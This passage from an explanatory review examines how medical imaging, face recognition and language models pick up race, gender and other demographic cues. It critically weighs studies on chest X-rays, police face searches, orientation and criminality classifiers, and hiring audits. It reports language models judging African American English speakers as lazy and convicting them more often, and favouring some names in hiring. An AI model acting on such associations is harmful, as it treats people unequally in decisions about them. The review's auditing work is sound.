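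The networks also succeeded at other hospitals, which limits how much habits specific to one hospital can explain. That success is weaker evidence against habits that hospitals share, because a network could use them everywhere, as the COVID-19 detectors did with the position of patients' shoulders. Exposure and view probably account for some of the signal, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it.

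Brightness may carry information about race even when all the anatomy is gone. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, predicted race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, ignoring where those pixels were. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average brightness (AUC 0.50). The two results are compatible because images with the same average can have different mixtures of dark and light. The cause can't be determined from these counts, because both a patient's tissues and the machine's settings affect the shades of grey.

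### Changing one feature at a time

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what the clues are, which saliency maps usually cannot show. They first trained a classifier to recognise Black patients in the Boston X-rays, with an AUC of 0.96, and then trained an image generator to reproduce the X-rays while preserving the classifier's answers. The generator has many internal settings, each controlling some aspect of the picture. The researchers turned each setting up and down, kept the ones that most changed the classifier's answer, and showed the altered images to a panel that included a radiologist, social scientists and engineers.

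The panel described three features. The classifier was more likely to predict "Black" when bones stood out more clearly, and less likely when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. More visible bones can indicate denser bones, and average bone density differs between racial groups in the United States. The panel warned against calling the difference in density a biological difference between races, because nutrition, environment and other conditions not recorded in the data also affect bone density.

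The panel thought that the other two features were probably confounded with race, meaning that something else was linked to both. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic lung disease. Some studies find that this disease is less common among Black people, but others find that doctors screen Black patients for it less often. High collarbones are typical of bedside images. Since Black Americans are in hospital more often, the panel expected high collarbones to make the answer "Black" more likely, but they made it less likely. The imbalance in the Boston collection may explain this.

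Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks still worked after the brightest parts of the image were removed. This seems to conflict with the result for bones, but both can be right, because a network may use bones when they are visible and other clues when they are not. The knee X-ray networks similarly switched to other clues when researchers removed the patterns they had been using. The altered images show that bones influence the classifier's answer, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them.

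The same method exposed a gender shortcut in photographs of the outside of the eye. When the generator added thicker eyeliner, a classifier's confidence rose both that the patient had low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, and that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel concluded that makeup was probably a confounder that developers would have to address before using such a model.

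A classifier also recognised patients' sex from photographs of the retina, where makeup plays no part, with an AUC of 0.94. It associated more visible blood vessels behind the retina with men, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in this collection, so even accurate predictions of sex may depend partly on which patients were in the data.

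### RadDiff

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used language models to put the differences between groups of X-rays into words. Their system looks at 20 images from each of two groups and suggests ways in which the groups differ. A second model then scores each suggestion on all the images:

score = average match with group A − average match with group B.

The system uses the best suggestions to guide another round and can zoom in on parts of the images. On 57 pairs of groups with a known difference, its top suggestion was right 47% of the time, counting a partial match as half. On the hardest pairs, the figure was 23%.

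To study race, the researchers trained a classifier on 5,000 X-rays each from white, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They then compared the X-rays that it attributed to white patients and to Asian patients with more than 95% confidence. The white group had more large hernias and more implanted ports, which doctors use to give drugs into a vein. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian group mentioned normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. The pattern was similar for white and Black patients, with more fluid around the lungs and more tubes in the white group.

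Shen and colleagues conclude that race recognition relies mostly on non-biological confounders, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The system describes how two sets of images differ. They never removed a port or a tube from an image to test whether the classifier's prediction changed. The descriptions also aren't fully consistent, since the longer list for Asian patients includes more tubes and catheters too. A hernia or fluid around the lungs is a condition of the patient's body, although social circumstances may affect who gets it and who gets an X-ray.

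In the earlier study by Gichoya and colleagues, the networks recognised race in patients with no recorded disease almost as well as in everyone else, while the diagnoses alone predicted it poorly. The networks therefore cannot have relied mainly on differences in illness. *RadDiff* also treats the normal-looking Asian images as a sign of underdiagnosis, but its classifier predicted race, not disease, and the Asian group may simply contain more healthy patients.

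### Containing race and using it

A complete list of the clues would not show whether a diagnostic model uses them when diagnosing. To investigate, Banerjee and colleagues applied a probe to a network trained to detect disease. The probe recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, which they took as a sign that the network had learned race while learning to diagnose. The 2022 paper also suggested that models appear to use this ability in ways that produce different health outcomes for different racial groups, although its experiments did not measure these outcomes.

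Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that a probe cannot support this conclusion. The last layer of a network multiplies each internal value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are just two internal values, a and b, and

disease score = a + b
race score = a − b.

Both scores depend on both values, and a probe could recover the race score exactly. But if a rises by 1 and b falls by 1, the race score changes by 2 and the disease score stays the same, so this network encodes race without using it for diagnosis. If the disease score were 2a − b instead, the same change would raise it by 3, and race and diagnosis would be entangled.

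To test what a successful probe means, Glocker and colleagues applied the same probe to four networks. Two were trained to detect disease, one on all the patients in CheXpert and the other on only the white patients. The third was trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth was untrained, with random internal numbers.

| Network under the probe | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
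|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe recognised race from the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, with no X-rays, as well as from those of a network trained to diagnose patients. The first network cannot have learned race as a diagnostic shortcut, so the probe must be using general visual features that are enough to recognise race. A probe for sex also gave an AUC above 0.90 on that network.

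The researchers then trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for disease was almost the same as the ordinary diagnostic network's, though learning race explicitly might have changed it if race were useful for diagnosis. The combined network recognised race much better than the probe on the ordinary network did, by about 0.17 on average, so the ordinary network encoded race only weakly compared with a network trained to recognise it.

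Finally, they looked at the main directions in which the networks' internal values varied between patients. In the combined network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated ill from healthy patients but did not obviously separate them by race or sex. Some statistical tests still found differences, particularly in the network's output for fluid around the lungs, which was distributed differently for Black patients.

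Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they caution that their methods could miss a weak link. They examined only the four directions in which each network's 1,024 internal values varied most. Their best-supported finding is that a probe's ability to detect race in a model does not show that the model uses it. A direct test would change only the race information inside a diagnostic model, which is difficult because nobody can say exactly what that information consists of.

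### Underdiagnosis and the mix of patients

Concern about race recognition grew out of earlier findings of unequal errors. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how often models falsely declare a patient healthy, an especially dangerous mistake because the patient may then get no treatment. According to Gichoya and colleagues, the results mean that such models would wrongly clear more Black and female patients than white and male ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for poorer patients.

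Glocker and colleagues repeated part of this analysis with similar models and data. They set one cutoff for all patients, at which the model gave a false "no finding" result to 20% of those who did have a finding, and then calculated this rate for each racial group. Because the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, they also resampled the test set to remove these differences.

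| Falsely labelled "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original patients | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert, original patients | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the gap disappeared. Age differences can produce such a gap even if a model contains no information about race. Suppose a model wrongly clears 40% of ill patients under 50, whose disease tends to be milder, and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. If 30% of the ill white patients and 50% of the ill Black patients are under 50, the model will wrongly clear 19% of the white patients and 25% of the Black patients. The gap would vanish in a test set where both groups had the same mix of ages. Black patients in both collections were younger on average, by five to eight years in CheXpert.

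Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps barely changed, and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR had a 25% rate whichever hospital supplied the training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the mix of patients in the test caused the gaps. That is plausible, but two models trained on similar American data could also have learned the same bias.

Resampling helps identify a cause, but it doesn't remove the harm. In the example, a hospital that used the model would still send home a larger share of its ill Black patients, because its patients have the original mix of ages. The adjusted figures suggest that developers should examine how the model handles younger patients before trying to remove information about race from it.

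One gap remained in the resampled test. The CheXpert model missed fluid around the lungs in 28% of affected Black patients and 22% of affected white patients. In MIMIC-CXR the figures were 20% and 15%. Black patients also had fewer false alarms, so part of the gap comes from the model giving them lower scores in general. The cause is unclear. The labels may be faulty, for example if doctors systematically missed the disease in one group, and resampling cannot correct such errors.

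### Unequal errors at one cutoff

*Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (MIT News, 2024) describes a comparison of many models by a team including Haoran Zhang, Yuzhe Yang and Judy Gichoya. The models that were best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suggest that these models use demographic shortcuts. This would explain the pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it, since something else about a model or its training could both improve its demographic predictions and widen the gaps.

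In *AI in Medicine*, an article from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Schroeder (2026) describes the technology as "accurate, but not for everyone". *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) suggests that much of the inequality in performance comes from using the same cutoff for every group. It examined 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC in MIMIC-CXR, but 107 had a significant racial difference in false positive rates there, as did 54 in CheXpert. No racial difference in sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects, was significant in either dataset.

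A model can have the same AUC for two groups but different error rates, and an audit that compared only AUCs would miss the difference. The AUC for a group depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group. If the model scored every patient in one group 0.1 higher, their ranking would stay the same, but more of them would pass a cutoff shared by both groups.

The researchers also compared patients of different races within the same hospital, view position and age band. The difference in false positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models, so view and age don't fully explain it, although Lotter's correction and the resampled tests suggest that they contribute. The finding of equal AUCs is less certain, because a model could rank patients noticeably worse in one group without the difference being statistically significant. A racial difference in AUC typically had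 to exceed 0.066 to count as significant when the researchers adjusted only for the hospital, and 0.143 when they adjusted for all three factors.

All these error rates come from stored images, not from patients whose doctors relied on the models. By May 2024 the FDA had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT. Banerjee and colleagues complained in 2021 that the public documents for approved products did not report results for demographic groups. Without those results, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the products hospitals buy have the same gaps as the research models.

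## What face classifiers respond to

A face classifier assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, while face recognition software estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Both can make more mistakes for some groups than for others, and the best-known evidence concerns classifiers.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Two standard collections of test faces were mostly of people with lighter skin (79.6% and 86.2%), so a high average score on them showed little about accuracy for people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, balanced by sex and by skin type, which they judged on a scale dermatologists use.

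| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Nordic parliaments, so differences in how the parliaments photographed them could have contributed to the gap. But Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in the South African photographs alone.

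The companies then updated their systems. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon's system, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The retest used the same photographs, so companies that had prepared for it may have scored better than they would have on new ones.

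### Too few examples, or a shortcut?

A gap like this can arise without any shortcut. Suppose a classifier combines genuine facial measurements into one score and labels a face male when the score is above zero. In the group that makes up most of the training data, women score −2 on average and men +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier gets 2.3% of each sex wrong. In a second group, both averages are 1.2 higher, perhaps because face shapes differ slightly. The same cutoff now misclassifies 21% of the women and fewer than 0.1% of the men. Moving the cutoff to 1.2 for the second group would bring both rates back to 2.3%, but a model trained on few people from that group is unlikely to learn this.

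A shortcut could produce the same error rates as a shortage of examples. If most women in the training photographs wore makeup, a classifier might label a woman without makeup as male, much as the CelebA networks treated men as non-blond. To separate the two causes, researchers can add photographs of the neglected group while keeping makeup as common among them as before. If the errors fall, the group probably had too few examples. Researchers can also change only the makeup in a photograph. If the classifier's answer changes, that would indicate a shortcut.

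*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes tests of the second kind. Lightening or darkening the skin in a photograph had little effect on the answers, and cropping out the hair did not remove the gap. The researchers' explanations of individual predictions suggested that the classifiers relied instead on the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and that lip and eye makeup were strong signs of a female face. The makeup result suggests a shortcut, while the face-shape result is consistent with a shortage of examples, so both may have contributed. The evidence on skin colour is stronger than the evidence on face shape, because the researchers changed the colour directly.

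Equal numbers of training images do not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study in which every model was at least somewhat better at identifying one gender, although each had trained on as many images of women as of men. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) says researchers still poorly understand what causes the differences, partly because many have tested only commercial systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

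### Face recognition in police searches

Errors in classifying gender are a poor guide to errors in recognising people, because the tasks differ. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that pictures of two different people were less likely to be falsely matched if the gender classifier had got one of the pictures wrong. Recognition therefore needs its own tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known ones, and its September 2026 results still showed demographic disparities, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

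British police use software to identify people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. Each search compares an image with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports a test with 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The testers searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was not in the database, so any match was false. The software scores each match for similarity and returns only those above a threshold.

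| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black men | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 25 times as often as searches for Black men, so skin colour alone cannot explain the gap. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test measured only errors, so it is not evidence that a shortcut caused them rather than a shortage of training examples.

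A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the searched image. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches when the testers searched for every group equally often. When the testers weighted the searches to reflect arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%.

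A high threshold prevents most false matches but makes the software miss more correct matches. At a threshold of 0.90, it found the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

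The Home Office would not disclose which threshold the police now use. According to its summary, the system finds the correct person over 99% of the time at the police's setting. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The software is also old. Its maker released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The planned replacement did much better. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, within a range of thresholds, the replacement found the correct person in all 3,513 searches where that was possible and returned no false matches for any group. But the test photographs were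 mostly sharp and well framed, unlike a blurred frame from a security camera, and the laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

Police inspectors were still finding problems with facial recognition in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that they found the algorithm more often wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities, that some users upload blurred images, and that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the wrongful arrest of a man named Choudhury, who offered proof that he had been at work meetings in Southampton, about 100 miles away, on the day of the crime. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him once before.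 One case cannot show that his ethnicity caused the false match, but it shows how a wrongful arrest can expose someone to a false match later.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Some researchers have claimed that software can infer a person's character or private life from their face. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating website. They labeled each person's orientation by the gender of the partners he or she was looking for. An existing face recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict orientation from those numbers.

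Given one photograph each of a gay and a heterosexual man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, its accuracy was 71%. With five photographs per person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges, who saw one photograph per person, were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Each pair included one gay person, which makes the task easier than finding gay people in a population. In a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the classifier rated most likely to be gay were gay.

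Wang and Kosinski linked the result to a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They pointed out that gay men's faces looked slightly more feminine on average, and lesbians' slightly more masculine, and that a classifier using only the outline of the face still did better than chance. They also acknowledged differences in grooming and expression. To check that the classifier had not just learned patterns specific to one website, they tested it on gay men's Facebook photographs, which it distinguished from heterosexual men's dating photographs 74% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the classifier was relying on features of the website, but gay men may well present themselves similarly on both sites.

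Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell proposed such an explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Heterosexual women reported wearing eyeshadow more often than lesbians did, and gay men were more likely than heterosexual men to wear glasses. The researchers then considered pairs of one heterosexual woman and one lesbian. If they guessed that the woman who wore eyeshadow was heterosexual, and chose at random when both or neither wore it, they were right for 63% of pairs. Using six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost the classifier's score for one photograph. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also suggested that heterosexual men more often photograph themselves from below,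 which makes the jaw look larger. Even an apparent difference in bone structure could therefore come from the camera angle.

The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to match the classifier's accuracy on women, but not that the classifier used that information, because survey respondents weren't matched to photographs in the dating data. John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested both explanations on 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. His version of the network was right for 68% of pairs of men and 77% of pairs of women. The basic finding held up, although this time men were harder to classify than women.

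Leuner's other results only partly support the critics. The angle of the head was not correlated with orientation in his data, and deliberate changes to a person's makeup, glasses, facial hair or pose did not change the models' predictions. But a model that saw only heavily blurred faces still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Blurring leaves little more than a face's brightness and main colours, yet the model kept most of its advantage over guessing. Those colours could reflect lighting, a tan, makeup or the photograph's setting as easily as anything biological.

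The photographs clearly contain information about sexual orientation, but no experiment has shown that bone structure supplies much of it, and the specific cues the critics named probably do not explain all of it. A better test would recruit people without using dating sites, photograph them all with the same camera, lighting and neutral expression, and ask them to remove makeup and glasses. If accuracy fell to near chance, the likely explanation for the earlier results would be how people presented themselves in their photographs.

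### Criminality from identity photographs

For *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they counted as criminals, and trained a network that told the two groups apart with almost 90% accuracy. They argued that a computer, unlike a human judge, has no prejudices about faces. But the network learned from labels that depended on whom police suspected and courts convicted, and those decisions could be prejudiced.

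The two groups' photographs also came from different sources. Wu and Zhang downloaded the non-criminals' photographs from the internet and got the criminals' from police wanted notices and a city police department. As with the COVID-19 detectors, any difference between the sources was therefore also a difference between the labels. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov noticed that in the six examples printed in Wu and Zhang's paper, all three non-criminals wore white collars and none of the criminals did. A man is also more likely to look pleasant in a photograph that he or his employer puts on a website.

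Facial expression would explain the measurements that Wu and Zhang thought most revealing. They reported that criminals had a more curved upper lip and a roughly 20% smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. A slight smile flattens the upper lip and pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which widens that angle. The critics concluded that the network had probably learned to tell a faint smile from a frown.

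Wu and Zhang replied that all the pictures were ordinary identity photographs, not police mugshots, and that they had cropped out the clothing, which answers the objection about collars. They said that Chinese students and colleagues could not see smiles in the non-criminal faces but did find those faces somewhat more relaxed. A network could use that difference in expression whether or not people would call it a smile. Wu and Zhang never tested men from both groups photographed by the same people under the same conditions, so the accuracy figure doesn't support a link between face shape and crime.

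### Gender in the rest of the picture

A person's face is only one source of information about gender in a photograph. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether annotators had described the person in a photograph as male or female. Before training, they removed different parts of the photographs, which came from two large collections of everyday scenes, COCO and OpenImages. The table gives the results for COCO.

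| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Background, with the person's exact outline filled in | 0.796 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.754 |
| The person's silhouette | 0.748 |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Body pose alone, at a standard size and position | 0.580 |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.580 |

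An image's average colour, recorded as three numbers, carries a little information about gender. Meister and colleagues think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, often of people with lighter skin. The model tended to associate small, active poses with men and large, still ones with women. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women. Even ten object types chosen at random predicted gender with an AUC of 0.58.

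The researchers doubt that "gender" meaningfully describes what such a model predicts, because it might be predicting the gender of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella. When the whole person was visible, the model classified women playing tennis and men in still close-ups more confidently, so it did not rely on the setting alone.

Hiding gender from a model is difficult with pictures, as it is with résumés, because covering the person leaves the clues in the background. The researchers also examined a method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background. Erasing pixels at random would have taken an even larger share from the background, because people fill only about 13% to 18% of a typical COCO picture. The more serious problem is that the method erased about a fifth of all background pixels, which may include the objects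 a model is supposed to recognise. For example, a skateboard is a clue to gender in these pictures, and removing that clue means hiding the skateboard.

Meister and colleagues stress that these clues do not necessarily affect a model trained for another task. They recommend that developers keep the information and measure errors separately for women and men and for each setting. A model might recognise skateboards equally well on average in images of women and men, but still miss a skateboard when a woman is riding it.

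## Race and gender in language models

A name, an occupation or a turn of phrase in text can be a clue to gender or race, just as a skateboard in a photograph can be a clue to gender. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn many of these clues because developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous collections of text.

Suppose "she" follows the words "the nurse said that" nine times as often as "he" does in the training text. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average cross-entropy error of 0.69 on these sentences, while a model that gives "she" 90% has an average of 0.33. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportions in the text, whether they come from employment figures, prejudice or writers' habits.

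The association between "nurse" and "she" is not a shortcut while the model's task is to predict text, because "she" will probably follow "nurse" in new text too. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same model for a different task, such as choosing between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Developers also train chatbots further on people's judgements, partly to stop them from expressing prejudice, so a test of a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of both stages of training.

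### The word-association test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured the associations that come from text alone. They used word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers and give similar lists to words from similar contexts. Other researchers had trained these vectors on about 840 billion words of web text.

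Their test copies a psychological one that measures how quickly people pair words. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos, measures how similar two words are. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

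and the test compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

If d is zero, the two sets of targets have the same average association. The largest possible value is 2.

| Targets (X, Y) | Attributes (A, B) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
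| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Maths words, arts words | Male, female | 1.06 |

The word vectors also reflected facts about employment. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of American jobs in that occupation. The test cannot distinguish an accurate statistic from a stereotype, and researchers who tried to remove gender from word vectors had to decide which associations to keep. A large effect size (d) also does not show that any system uses the association to make a decision.

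Outsiders cannot inspect the internal values of most commercial chatbots, so in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues used written prompts instead of vectors. They gave chatbots a list of words and asked them to match each word with one of two names typical of different groups. Models that passed direct tests of prejudice still produced stereotyped pairings. Similarly, people can sincerely support equality but respond faster to stereotyped pairs. But the models had little besides stereotypes on which to base their matches, so this test, too, is better evidence of the associations models contain than of how they treat people.

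### Judging speakers by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied bias in settings closer to real decisions. It compared texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with texts in Standard American English, without mentioning race to the models. The dialect has its own grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now.

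Linguists have long studied such attitudes by playing recordings of one person speaking in two dialects and asking listeners to describe each "speaker". The researchers adapted this method for five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They put a text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. In one version of the test, both texts in a pair had the same meaning. The score for an adjective x was

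average over pairs of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English)].

A positive score means the dialect made the adjective more likely. The adjectives with the highest scores included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Black people directly, its strongest associations were favourable, such as "intelligent". Further training on human feedback had apparently removed the open prejudice but not the prejudice against the dialect.

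The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The comparison shows that the way someone writes can affect a model's answer, but the figures don't predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides a case on one line of text. The researchers also checked whether the models had a general bias against any dialect or any departure from standard spelling and grammar, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the results.

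*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked native speakers to rate replies to messages in ten varieties of English. They rated the replies to non-standard varieties 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 did but stereotyped more. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested linked German dialects with negative traits. But telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect, the reverse of what the earlier American study would suggest. One possible reason is that developers have worked harder to prevent open prejudice about race than about regional speech.

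### Paired résumés

In a 2004 experiment, economists sent employers made-up résumés, and applicants with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 14 language models in place of the employers.

The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers showed the models one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether that person should get a phone interview. They reduced random variation in the answers as far as the software allowed.

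Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It chose the white-coded name in 953 of them and the Black-coded name in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. The standard test for such data compares the two counts:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

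A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The gap was also larger than the 1.6 points found in the experiment with 108 large American companies.

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white-coded names (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
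| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names and four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 models tested favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then became more precise. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suspected the same cause. Neither study tested this explanation by comparing a model before and after the extra training. The evidence for a change over time also depends on a single model from 2023, so it is safer to conclude that recent models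 lack the old bias than that the bias reversed across the whole field.

Applicants' names can affect a model's answers more than a small overall gap suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B, the most consistent of the newer models, still gave different answers in 547 pairs. The names evidently affected the answers in ways that did not always follow race.

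One-word answers can hide a large difference in how a model treats two names, or exaggerate a small one. If the model's probability of "yes" is 95% for one name and 55% for the other, both applicants get a "yes" and the test records no difference. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the test records a full reversal. The job advertisements in the test gave the company, job title, location and date, but didn't describe the work. The researchers switched off the written reasoning that some newer models normally produce before answering. The results may not apply to employers who ask for scores or explanations.

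### When the job looks real

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much the details of a test can matter. They began with simple tests that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found bias close to zero, as earlier studies had. They then added information that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page.

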